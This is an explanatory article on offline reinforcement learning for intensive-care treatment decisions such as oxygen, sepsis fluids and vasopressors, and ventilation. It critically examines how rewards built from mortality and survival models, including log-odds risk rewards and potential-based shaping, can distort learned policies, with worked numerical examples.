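# Reinforcement learning for dosing and ventilation in intensive care, and the validity of rewards built from survival models

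## How software learns treatment decisions from intensive-care records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns to make a sequence of decisions by maximising a numerical reward. In principle, it suits intensive care well. Staff adjust the same few treatments many times a day, each adjustment affects the next, and hospital computers record the treatments and the patient's responses in detail. Researchers use these records to train a policy, a rule that maps the available information about a patient to a treatment choice, and hope that clinicians will one day consult it at the bedside. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 studies of this kind from 2010 to 2019. Seventeen came from the last three years of the search, and 16 concerned drug doses.

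The software learns only from records of the decisions clinicians made and the outcomes that followed, without trying any treatments on patients during training. This is called offline reinforcement learning. The reward usually depends on whether the patient survived or on a model's estimate of the patient's risk of death.

### The decisions, and why clinicians disagree about them

Supplemental oxygen is the simplest case. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Assisted Oxygen Therapy for COVID-19 Patients Under Intensive Care*, trained a policy to choose a flow anywhere between 0 and 60 litres a minute. When a patient cannot breathe adequately alone, a mechanical ventilator takes over, and staff choose the size of each breath (the tidal volume), the pressure left in the lungs between breaths (positive end-expiratory pressure, or PEEP) and the fraction of oxygen in the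 gas. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management*, a review, covers EZ-Vent, a system that can suggest a change to any of these three settings. Many patients also need sedatives and opioids. Patients with sepsis, a response to infection in which organs begin to fail, receive intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.

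Most of these treatments can do harm if patients get too little or too much. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning Policies for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) point out that undertreated pain can disturb the heart and breathing and become chronic, but the drugs used to treat it can also be life-threatening. In *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019) report little clinical consensus about when and how to give fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. They note that vasopressors harm certain patients and that fluid overload is associated with worse outcomes.

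Trials have settled few of these questions. By a count that Liu and colleagues cite, only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care rest on randomised trials, most trials in the field find no benefit, and many patients are too ill to enter one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) uses this lack of evidence to argue for reinforcement learning. Supervised learning needs examples labelled with the right answer, and the medical literature has no agreed right answer for sepsis, whereas reinforcement learning needs only decisions and their consequences. Disagreement among clinicians helps because it lets the software compare different doses given to similar patients, although clinicians do not vary their doses at random.

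### The databases

Much of the research uses a few public databases. The best known is MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, which holds records from one hospital in Boston. Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers about 43,000 patients from 2001 to 2012. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, supplied Romero-Hernández and Camara with 47,144 stays by 30,087 adults, and *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) with records of 12,209 patients on insulin infusions. The eICU Collaborative Research Database pools records from many American hospitals. *medR* (2026) uses it to study ventilator settings and uses MIMIC-IV to study sepsis. AmsterdamUMCdb holds similar records from a Dutch university hospital.

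Many studies use MIMIC, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence than agreement between studies from different hospitals. For example, Peng and colleagues studied 15,415 sepsis patients, and Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) studied 19,275 in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Both groups took their patients from MIMIC-III and used the same definition of sepsis and the same four-hour windows.

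### One stay as a decision process

Researchers prepare a stay for an algorithm by dividing it into time steps and recording four things for each: the patient's state, the action clinicians took, the reward, and the next state. This model is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything relevant from the patient's past.

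Gottesman and colleagues describe a typical version for sepsis. They built the state from 47 features, including vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data, averaged or summed over four hours. They sorted fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, which makes 25 possible actions per step. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survived and negative if the patient died.

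These choices change the treatments the software recommends. Gottesman and colleagues assigned each patient's condition to one of 100 clusters. When they reran the clustering from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%. The list of actions also matters. A policy that could only decide whether to intubate recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, and the excess disappeared once fluids and vasopressors were added to the list.

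This example of the arithmetic uses an invented patient with pneumonia who is receiving oxygen and whose record has three time steps. The reward, taken from Zheng and colleagues, is +15 at the end if she survives and −15 if she dies.

| Time step | State | Action (oxygen flow) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Oxygen saturation 88%, 32 breaths a minute | 50 L/min | 0 |
| 1 | Oxygen saturation 93%, 26 breaths a minute | 40 L/min | 0 |
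| 2 | Oxygen saturation 95%, 20 breaths a minute | 25 L/min | +15 (she survives) |

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Zheng and colleagues set γ at 0.99, so her return from the start is 0 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 15 = 14.70. If she had died at the end of the same three steps, it would have been −14.70.

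The delay hardly matters with a discount factor this close to 1, but it matters a lot with the 0.95 that Gottesman and colleagues used, given rewards of ±100 and stays that averaged 13 steps. Survival after 13 steps is worth 0.95¹³ × 100, or about 51, while survival after six is worth about 74. Death at those steps scores about −51 and −74, so a policy scores higher if it postpones a death, even without preventing it. A policy's value is its average return over a group of patients. With the 21% mortality in this group, the clinicians' own practice has a value of about 0.51 × (79 − 21), or 30.

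Fixed time steps are a simplification, because clinicians do not act exactly every four hours. Frost and Harris instead place a decision at each of 376,310 blood glucose measurements and discount future rewards by the minute.

### How the Q-function spreads the outcome backwards

Because a single reward at the end of a stay does not show which earlier decisions contributed to it, reinforcement learning usually relies on the Q-function, which is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following a given policy afterwards. In the oxygen example, ignoring the small discount, a Q-value of 9 for "40 L/min at step 1" corresponds to an 80% chance of survival, since 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 15 = 9.

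The software starts with poor guesses and improves them with the Bellman equation, which equates the value of an action now with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next. Q-learning, the classic algorithm, applies it to one recorded step at a time:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s and a are the state and action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over every action a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate towards its target. Suppose the current estimate for 40 L/min at step 1 is 9, and the best action at step 2 has an estimated value of 12. The reward at step 1 is zero, so the target is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. With α at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target, from 9 to 9.29. Over thousands of stays, repeated updates bring the final outcome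 into the estimates for the earliest decisions.

Fitted Q-iteration does the same for all recorded steps at once. It computes a target for each step, fits a regression model to the targets, and repeats the process with the new estimates. Each round carries a reward back one more time step, so choosing the number of rounds is partly a clinical decision. In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) ran ten rounds on hourly data. Stays averaged 80 hours, but an injury can affect the estimated value of only those decisions made in about the ten hours before it.

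Finding the action with the highest Q-value is harder when the dose is continuous than when there are only 25 actions to compare. Actor-critic methods handle continuous doses with two neural networks. The critic estimates the Q-function. The actor takes the patient's state as input and outputs a dose, such as 37.5 L/min, and training shifts that dose in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Training alternates between the two networks, so the critic's estimates are updated as the actor's policy changes. Zheng and colleagues used an algorithm of this type called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). The actor is trained on the critic's estimates rather than directly on patient outcomes, so errors in those estimates carry over into its doses.

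### Why rare actions look too good

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes learning from fixed records as answering "what if" questions. A learned policy can outperform the clinicians' policy (the pattern of choices in the records) only by choosing differently, and the more its choices differ, the fewer cases there are to learn from.

The problem starts with the maximum in the Bellman update. Suppose that hundreds of patients resembling the invented one at step 2 received about 25 L/min, and the estimate for that flow is a well-founded 12. Three others received 5 L/min and all three lived, so the estimate for 5 L/min is 14.8. The maximum is therefore 14.8, and successive updates carry this inflated figure back to steps 1 and 0. Estimates from little data err in both directions, but taking the maximum selects those that err upwards. *Off-Policy Deep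 Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the underlying problem extrapolation error. Software that can experiment tends to correct the error by trying the overrated action, getting a disappointing result and lowering the estimate, but software limited to fixed records cannot test the action.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated hopping robot. They trained DDPG, the algorithm that Zheng and colleagues applied to oxygen, on fixed batches of recorded movement. The DDPG agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, even when both learned from the same data throughout training. When the batch held a million steps of expert behaviour, the DDPG agent soon began choosing actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

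In sepsis research by Gottesman and colleagues, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which indicate severe organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the records received aggressive treatment, and many died. The records included almost no very sick patients who went untreated, so there was little data to lower the software's estimate of how well they would do without treatment.

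Offline methods respond by keeping the policy near recorded practice, and they differ mainly in how they define "near":

- Peng and colleagues looked up the 300 recorded states most similar to the patient's and barred any action that clinicians had taken in less than 1% of them.
- Fujimoto and colleagues trained one network to propose actions like those in the data and let the Q-function choose only among its proposals. *medR* uses this method for sepsis and ventilation.
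- *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) changes the estimates instead. Its training pushes Q-values down so that the estimated value of the policy falls below the true one.
- Romero-Hernández and Camara penalised the actor by the squared distance between its dose and the dose the clinician gave.

Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues studied 78 children on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body oxygenates the blood. For every type of patient state, they counted how often clinicians had raised, lowered or kept each setting. They let the software overrule clinicians only among choices with at least 5, 10 or 15 recorded cases, depending on the run. For example, if clinicians kept the blood flow steady in 70% of similar hours, raised it in 25% and lowered it in 5%, and "lower" falls short of the threshold, the policy keeps the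 5% probability for "lower" and assigns the other 95% to whichever of "keep" and "raise" has the higher Q-value. The constrained policy disagreed with clinicians 71% less than unconstrained fitted Q-iteration did, and its estimated value was higher than that of a policy that imitated them. That estimate comes from the same small set of records through off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a policy would perform from records that different decisions produced.

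All these constraints protect against wild guesses, but they limit how much a policy can improve on clinicians' decisions. If every clinician in the records makes the same mistake, a policy that must stay close to what they did will make it too. A large number of cases also does not guarantee a fair comparison, because clinicians may have given a common treatment mostly to their sickest patients.

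### Survival models

The other method, survival modelling, comes from medical statistics and is much older. A survival model estimates a patient's chance of surviving for a given time. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains it through two quantities. The survival function S(t) is the probability of living beyond time t. The hazard h(t) is the rate of death at time t among those who have lived that long. Knowing either one is enough to calculate the other.

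Unlike ordinary prediction models, survival models account for censoring, which occurs when a patient's outcome is only partly known. If a patient moves to another hospital on day 3 and nobody learns what happened next, the analyst knows only that the patient survived at least three days. Survival models can use that partial information if patients lost to follow-up are as likely to die later as similar patients who are still being followed. This assumption is questionable in intensive care because people often leave the unit when they have recovered, so an analyst who treats discharge as ordinary censoring will overstate the risk of death.

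The most common survival model is the Cox proportional hazards model. In the notation of *CoxKAN*, a paper on newer alternatives, the hazard for a patient with characteristics x₁, x₂ and so on is

h(t, x) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) changes over time and is the same for every patient. The exponential multiplies it by a factor that is specific to each patient and stays fixed. In an invented example, the coefficients are 0.04 per year of age and 0.2 per unit of blood lactate, a marker of poor circulation. A patient ten years older than another, with lactate two units higher, then has about exp(0.4 + 0.4) ≈ 2.2 times the hazard at every moment. If the younger patient has a 95% chance of surviving seven days, the older patient's chance is 0.95^2.2, or about 89%.

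Researchers usually report the quality of such a model as a concordance index, or C-index. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one who died earlier had the higher predicted risk. As *The C-index Multiverse* (2025) notes, 1.0 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means no better than chance. Four invented patients are enough to compute one:

| Patient | What happened | Predicted risk of death within 7 days |
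|---|---|---|
| A | Died on day 2 | 30% |
| B | Transferred on day 3, outcome unknown | 25% |
| C | Died on day 5 | 10% |
| D | Alive on day 7 | 20% |

Patient A died while the other three were still alive, which gives three comparable pairs, and the model ranked all three correctly. C and D form a fourth pair, which the model ranked incorrectly because it predicted a higher risk for D, who outlived C. B cannot be compared with C or D, since nobody knows when or whether B died. The model ranked three of the four comparable pairs correctly, so its C-index is 0.75.

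If every predicted risk were halved, the order would not change, so the C-index would still be 0.75, although the model would now predict half as many deaths. *The C-index illusion* (2026) makes the general point that a model can rank patients almost perfectly while its probabilities are systematically wrong. Calibration is a separate property that describes how well the probabilities match the observed frequencies. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 92 recent survival papers and judged that about 72% relied on measures that did not fit their stated aims. Calibration matters for treatment policies because a reward or an estimated death rate uses the size of the predicted risk, not just its rank.

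### Four ways that mortality enters

Studies in this field often describe themselves as optimising survival, and the phrase covers four different procedures.

An outcome reward, as in the oxygen example, scores whether the patient survived. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a hospital study of drugs that remove excess fluid, uses +100 for discharge alive, −100 for death, and zero at every earlier step. Using 15 instead of 100 would not change the best policy as long as this is the only reward. The size matters when the reward has other parts. Romero-Hernández and Camara, for example, also penalised pain and gave death ten times the weight. An outcome reward needs no model because the outcome is recorded, but it provides little information. In the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues, a single number follows as many as 20 decisions.

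Peng and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate a patient's probability of death from current measurements, then rewarded the learner at each four-hour step by how far that estimate fell. Researchers also call this a survival-model reward, though the model need not be a survival model in the strict sense. Here it was a classifier that was right 73.1% of the time. The learner gets feedback at every step, but it is trained to lower the estimated risk, even where the estimate is wrong.

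Some designers use severity scores as a substitute for the outcome, rewarding improvement in a measure that clinicians already use. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describe a sepsis reward that penalised both high SOFA scores and increases in them. Designers often combine such terms with a reward for the outcome. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a study of steroid doses, the reward is +1 for survival, −1 for death and at most 0.10 for a fall of four or more SOFA points in one step. The cap is meant to stop the intermediate rewards from outweighing death.

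**Evaluating a finished policy with a survival model.** Zheng and colleagues trained their oxygen policy on observed survival and used a Cox model only to evaluate it afterwards. Where the recommended flow differed from the delivered flow by 10 L/min or more, the outcome under the recommended flow was unknown, so they predicted it with the Cox model, which had a C-index of 0.83. The estimated seven-day mortality under the policy was 5.37%, compared with 7.94% under physicians' care. Errors in the Cox model can distort this estimated benefit but cannot affect the recommended flows, because the model was not used in training.

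## What a reward built from predicted mortality asks for

When a fitted model supplies the reward, its errors affect the recommended doses. Researchers accept that risk because observed death is a poor training signal. It is rare, comes late, and depends on many things besides treatment. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (Nanayakkara, 2022) used hourly records of 18,472 sepsis patients. Although 1,828 of them died, only 0.07% of the recorded states were death states.

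### Why researchers replace death with predicted risk

Peng and colleagues chose predicted risk because a single result at the end of a stay gives little guidance on the decisions before it. *medR* adds that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment, so software can learn to credit actions that made no difference. Predicted risk, by contrast, changes within hours of a dose.

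Rare deaths also make policies hard to compare. In Peng and colleagues' cohort, 12.2% of patients died. Even a randomised trial would need about 16,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 11.2%, and the whole cohort has only 15,415. Estimates from past records are noisier still. Peng and colleagues report that they could not evaluate policies reliably when the objective was death itself. Nanayakkara argues that survivors of critical illness should not all count the same, because they often face readmission and shorter lives.

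Riachi and colleagues agree that a single final reward makes learning less efficient and value estimates more variable, but they consider it simpler and harder to get wrong. Researchers still use both final and intermediate rewards. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) compares its own reward with three common ones: final mortality, SOFA combined with blood lactate, and NEWS2, a warning score based on vital signs.

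### A sepsis policy trained on predicted risk

Peng and colleagues used fifty measurements from each four-hour window. One neural network compressed the patient's history into 128 numbers, which served as the state. The risk network estimated the probability of death, written f below, from the current measurements alone. Its test accuracy of 73.1% is hard to judge, because always predicting survival would be right for 88% of these patients, and the paper does not report whether the test cases had the same proportion of survivors.

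The reward is the fall in the log-odds of death from one window to the next. Odds are the chance of death divided by the chance of survival, so a 20% risk means odds of 0.25. With o for the current measurements and o′ for the next ones, the reward is

r = log [ f(o) / (1 − f(o)) ] − log [ f(o′) / (1 − f(o′)) ]

The reward is positive when the predicted risk falls. The paper's equation multiplies the second term by an extra f(o′), which is probably a misprint, because it contradicts the paper's description in words and would give a nonzero reward to most patients whose risk had not changed. Over about 186,000 recorded steps, the rewards ranged from −3 to 3.

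Peng and colleagues then built three policies. The kernel policy finds the 300 recorded states most like the patient's, keeps those from patients who survived, and copies the mix of treatments those patients received. The deep policy comes from a Q-network trained on the reward. The mixed policy weights the other two according to the patient's age, organ failure and several other features. The returns below are off-policy estimates with a discount factor of 0.99.

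| Policy | Estimated return | Agreement with physicians' actions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 3.76 | |
| Kernel | 4.46 | 30.5% |
| Deep | 4.23 | 15.1% |
| Mixed | 5.03 or 5.72 | 29.6% |

The mixed policy has two figures because the estimator needs a separate set of value estimates, and Peng and colleagues tried two.

The kernel and deep policies both score above physicians but differ from physicians' practice in opposite directions. The deep policy chose the maximum dose of both fluid and vasopressors 3.8 times as often as physicians did. Peng and colleagues treat this as a warning about the method and call for careful clinical judgement. The kernel policy chose no treatment about twice as often as physicians and rarely chose vasopressors, perhaps because the survivors whose treatment it copied were already healthier, which would be confounding by indication.

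The estimated benefit is also suspiciously large. Ignoring the discount, the gap between 3.76 and 5.72 corresponds to a sevenfold cut in the odds of death, which would lower a patient's risk from 12% to about 2%. It is hard to believe that changing fluid and vasopressor doses could do this, given that most trials in intensive care find no benefit. When Peng and colleagues resampled the test patients, the mixed policy sometimes scored below the policies it was compared with.

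### Whose improvement counts

A log-odds reward values the same number of lives very differently, depending on how sick the patients are.

| Change in predicted risk | Deaths prevented per 100 patients | Reward per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | 10 | 0.41 |
| 20% to 10% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 2% to 1% | 1 | 0.70 |

For each death prevented, lowering the risk of death from 2% to 1% increases the reward about 17 times as much as lowering it from 60% to 50%. In general, a small reduction in risk from p increases the reward by about 1/(p(1 − p)) times the size of the reduction. This multiplier is lowest at 50%, so the reward gives the least credit for helping the patients whose survival is most in doubt.

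These weights distort the average return, although they do not make a policy neglect one patient for the sake of another, because it chooses for one patient at a time. For example, suppose 90 patients have a 2% risk of death and ten have a 50% risk. A new policy that halved the risk of the 90 and raised that of the ten to 70% would prevent 0.9 deaths and cause two, yet its average reward would be +0.55.

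The weights can also change the choice for a single patient when the result of a treatment is uncertain. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of death. Treatment A always lowers it to 10%. Treatment B lowers it to 1% half the time and raises it to 25% otherwise, for an average of 13%. The reward is 0.81 for A and averages 1.46 for B, so the software learns to choose B even though three more patients in every 100 die. If the reward were equal to the fall in probability, the software would learn to choose A.

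Peng and colleagues chose log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly narrow range. Subtracting one log-odds prediction from the next also removes a bias introduced in training, an advantage they do not mention. They trained the risk network on equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors, which multiplies the predicted odds of death by about seven and so adds the same constant to every log-odds prediction.

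### What the rewards add up to

Write L₀ for the log-odds of death at the start of a stay, L₁ for the log-odds one step later, and so on up to the last recorded value, L_N. Without discounting, the return is

(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (L_{N−1} − L_N) = L₀ − L_N

The predictions in between cancel, so the return depends only on the first and last predictions, not on whether the patient lived. Suppose two patients arrive with a predicted risk of 40% and both have a risk of 15% at the last measurement. One goes home and the other dies suddenly an hour later. Both stays have a return of 1.33. Deaths influenced the risk network during training, but a patient's own death does not affect that patient's return unless the designer adds a final reward.

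With a discount factor γ below 1, the cancellation is incomplete:

return = L₀ − γ^(N−1) L_N − (1 − γ) [ L₁ + γL₂ + … + γ^(N−2) L_{N−1} ]

The term in square brackets has one entry for every step between the first and the last, so it depends on the length of the stay. A step with no change in predicted risk has zero reward, but it delays every later change, and later changes are discounted more. Extra steps therefore raise the return if they postpone a rise in risk and lower it if they postpone a fall.

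For example, suppose treatment lowers a patient's risk from 20% to 10%, and the risk later climbs back to 20%. The fall adds 0.81 to the return immediately, but the later rise subtracts less because it is discounted. With γ at 0.99 and four-hour steps, the return is about 0.05 if the improvement lasts one day and 0.37 if it lasts ten, even though the patient's risk ends where it started. A delay may be worth something to a patient, but here the discount factor sets its value, rather than any clinical judgement. In Peng and colleagues' data, with about 12 steps per patient, the effect is usually small.

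### A forecast that assumes clinicians carry on

A mortality model estimates how often patients with certain measurements died under the care they received. Its forecast therefore reflects the effects of whatever clinicians usually did next. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the forecast chance of survival is the value of the patient's state under the clinicians' policy.

This is enough for one step of improvement. Suppose software chooses the action that leads to the highest forecast survival on average in every state. If the forecasts are exact and the state includes everything relevant, the resulting policy is at least as good as the clinicians'. Changing the first action helps if clinicians take over afterwards, changing the next one helps in the same way, and so on through the stay. The argument requires forecasts on the probability scale, because choosing by log-odds can lead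 to the wrong treatment, as in the example of A and B.

*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) notes that one step of policy improvement may not be enough to reach the best policy. Further steps require estimating the new policy's value, but the records contain only outcomes under the old one. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) compared one step with repeated improvement on simulated robots. On one hopping task, a single step scored 83, while repeated improvement scored 53 or 54 because each round built on the previous round's overestimates. Repeated improvement did better on some tasks where the data came from random behaviour and covered many actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues favour one step when the recorded policy is already fairly good but covers few alternatives, as in intensive care.

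A newer study, *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026), found more favorable results for repeated steps. It replaced one large step with four smaller ones, each held close to the policy before it. When only small departures from the recorded actions were allowed, four steps scored 69 on average and one step scored 67. With larger departures, the averages were 80 and 42. A separate comparison found no average gain from holding each step close to the previous policy rather than to the first. These results also come from simulated robots, where researchers can run the finished policy and see how well it does.

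With γ at 0.99, Peng and colleagues' learner plans long sequences of its own choices, then scores the state they lead to with a mortality forecast that assumes clinicians' care. A hypothetical policy might keep oxygen low throughout the recorded period, with the patient's oxygen saturation at 90% at the last measurement. Among past patients with that reading, only 10% died, because clinicians usually raised the oxygen within the hour. The policy would keep it low, so the true risk might be 30%. The reward would still use 10%, which assumes an increase in oxygen that the policy would not make.

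Riachi and colleagues make this objection in general terms, arguing that the predicted probability of death depends on the clinicians' policy and may differ under the learned one. They add that the error can change which policy the software learns, because Peng and colleagues' reward lacks the mathematical form that would prevent this.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell identified that form in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer keeps the original reward and chooses a potential, Φ, which assigns a number to every state. For a move from state s to state s′, the designer then adds

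F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that adding F does not change which policies are best. Klassen (2016) gives the proof in lecture slides on the paper. Adding F lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policies unless the designer knows more about how states follow one another.

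The rule guards against rewarding progress without penalizing its loss. Klassen describes an early experiment in which software learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles.

The invented pneumonia patient from the first section shows how shaping works with a risk model. She received an outcome reward of +15 after three steps, with γ at 0.99. The potential is the expected final reward given the model's predicted risk, 15 × (1 − 2 × predicted risk), and it is zero once the stay ends.

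| Time step | Predicted risk | Potential | Outcome reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 6 | 0 | 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 2.91 | 2.91 |
| 1 | 20% | 9 | 0 | 0.99 × 12 − 9 = 2.88 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 10% | 12 | +15 | 0 − 12 = −12 | 3.00 |

The learner now receives about 3 at every step instead of 15 at the end. The discounted return is 8.70, which is the original 14.70 minus the starting potential of 6. If the model had wrongly put her risk at 60% at step 1, the three totals would be −8.97, 14.88 and 3.00. The return would still be 8.70, so in theory even a bad risk model does no harm.

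The theorem requires that the potential depend only on the state and that F use the same discount factor as the return. If stays end, the final potential must also be zero, as Grześ (2017) explained in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Over a stay of N steps, shaping changes the return by γ^NΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the policy's actions can affect the first term. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and the other worth 100 with a potential of 10. Unless the designer sets both potentials to zero, the software chooses the worthless ending for any γ above about 0.1. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the same condition applies when a designer cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps, as researchers often do with hospital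 stays.

Peng and colleagues' reward resembles shaping with minus the log-odds as the potential, but it omits the γ and does not set the final potential to zero. More importantly, it has no outcome reward whose optimal policy shaping could preserve. Correcting only the first two points would have given every policy the same return from a given starting state, leaving the software nothing to learn. The reward therefore distinguishes between policies only through its departures from the theorem, chiefly its inclusion of the last predicted risk.

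A drawback of correct shaping is that it keeps the patient's death in the return, along with the noise that Peng and colleagues wanted to avoid. The guarantee also concerns the best policy, which software may not find from limited data. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose Q-values start at the potential. With enough experience of every action, the starting point stops mattering. In fixed records, however, some actions never occur in some states, so the risk model determines how those actions rank against recorded ones. If the best recorded action is worth 9 and the risk model sets the potential at 12, an unrecorded action starts at 12 and nothing in the data can lower it. With a potential of 6, the same action would rank below the recorded one.

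Shaping also does not always speed up learning. Müller and Kudenko gave software the ideal potential for a simple grid maze. When all its Q-values started at 1 or −1, it still had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. They also show that a small improvement can produce a negative shaping reward. In the pneumonia example, this would happen if the patient's risk fell from 10% to 9.7%.

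Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a good potential may not help much because the learner still has to work out the long-term consequences of each action. They propose shortening how far ahead the learner looks and using a guess at each state's value in place of later rewards. Learning then needs less data, but errors in the guess can change the policy. In their small example, a poor guess led to the wrong policy when they halved the discount factor. Designers of treatment policies face the same trade-off between relying on a mortality model to reduce noise and waiting for the outcome so that the model's errors are harmless.

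### Keeping the outcome in the reward

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) combined predicted risk with the actual outcome in its reward. It used 21,189 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III and gave +1 for discharge and −1 for death. At every other step, the reward was the fall in a mortality index, a model's estimate of the probability of death. The index had an area under the curve of 0.85, meaning that 85% of the time it gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that ended in death than to one that ended in survival. It predicted death better than the SOFA score, but at the threshold the paper examined, only about a third of the cases it flagged ended in death.

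Without discounting, a patient's return is the first predicted risk minus the last, plus 1 if the patient survives or minus 1 if the patient dies. The difference between the two risks always lies between −1 and 1, so including the outcome prevents any patient who dies from scoring higher than one who survives, which is the worst fault of a reward based on predictions alone.

But the last prediction still affects the score, because Liu, Greenstein and colleagues do not cancel it at the end. Suppose 90% of patients survive under policy A and the average last predicted risk is 20%, while under policy B 88% survive and the average is 10%. The first prediction is the same for both and can be left out, so A scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 and B scores 0.76 − 0.10 = 0.66. B scores higher although two more patients in every 100 die. Adding the last predicted risk back at the final step would satisfy Grześ's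 condition, and A would then score higher.

Adding the index to the reward changed what the software learned. The average recommended fluid dose fell from 485 to 419 mL per four hours, and the share of clinicians' actions that the software rejected as inferior fell from 69.9% to 64.0%. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues suggest that the combined reward may be closer to what clinicians aim for, since clinicians try to stabilise a patient in the short term as well as prevent death. That is plausible, but closer agreement with clinicians does not show that more patients would live.

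Nanayakkara redesigned the objective instead. The goal is to maximise the probability of surviving the intensive-care stay. A hazard model estimates h(s, a), the chance that a patient in state s who receives action a dies within the next hour. The Q-function then satisfies

Q(s, a) = (1 − h(s, a)) × the average of max Q(s′, a′) over possible next states

with a value of 1 at release and 0 at death. The chance of surviving the next hour takes the place of the discount factor, so danger lowers a state's value and mere delay does not. Because the hazard covers only one hour and depends on the current action, it does not assume that clinicians will manage the rest of the stay. This largely answers Riachi and colleagues' objection. In principle, a clinician could also read a Q-value of 0.85 directly as an 85% chance of survival.

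That reading does not quite fit the trained version, because recorded deaths already enter with a value of 0, and multiplying by the chance of survival counts the same risk of death twice. If 20% of patients in some state die within the hour and the rest go home, the true chance of survival is 80%, but the formula gives 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

Oversampling deaths adds another error. Because deaths were rare, Nanayakkara trained the hazard model on data with a much higher proportion of them than the records contain, and the paper describes no correction. Stays averaged about 140 hours. At the true average risk of death, 0.07% an hour, about 91% of patients would survive that long. If oversampling raised the estimate to 1% an hour, predicted survival would be 24%. A similar distortion cancels out in Peng and colleagues' reward, but here it compounds at every step.

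Nanayakkara compared the method with an ordinary reward of +1 for release and −1 for death. When both sets of values were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the ordinary Q-values had a median above 0.75 even in the last 24 hours before a death. The survival values separated patients who lived from those who died much more clearly. This makes them more believable, but choosing a treatment depends on differences between the values of actions in the same state, which this comparison does not test.

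The recommendations were further from usual care. The survival policy chose neither fluids nor vasopressors in 60% of states, compared with 28% for clinicians. Among patients who later died, its vasopressor use stayed close to clinicians' and also declined as death approached. Clinicians may have stopped these drugs because families had decided against further life support, but the software had no record of such decisions, and Nanayakkara could not explain why the policy followed the same pattern. Nanayakkara does not claim that the policy is better than clinicians' practice.

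## Why predicting death well does not show what a treatment does

A mortality model predicts deaths under current care, but to choose a treatment, clinicians need to know how many of the same patients would live under different care. Records show each patient's outcome under only one course of treatment, so any estimate has to compare patients who may have differed before treatment began. Accuracy and the C-index compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so a high score shows only that a model predicts death well under current care.

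### How a helpful treatment can look deadly

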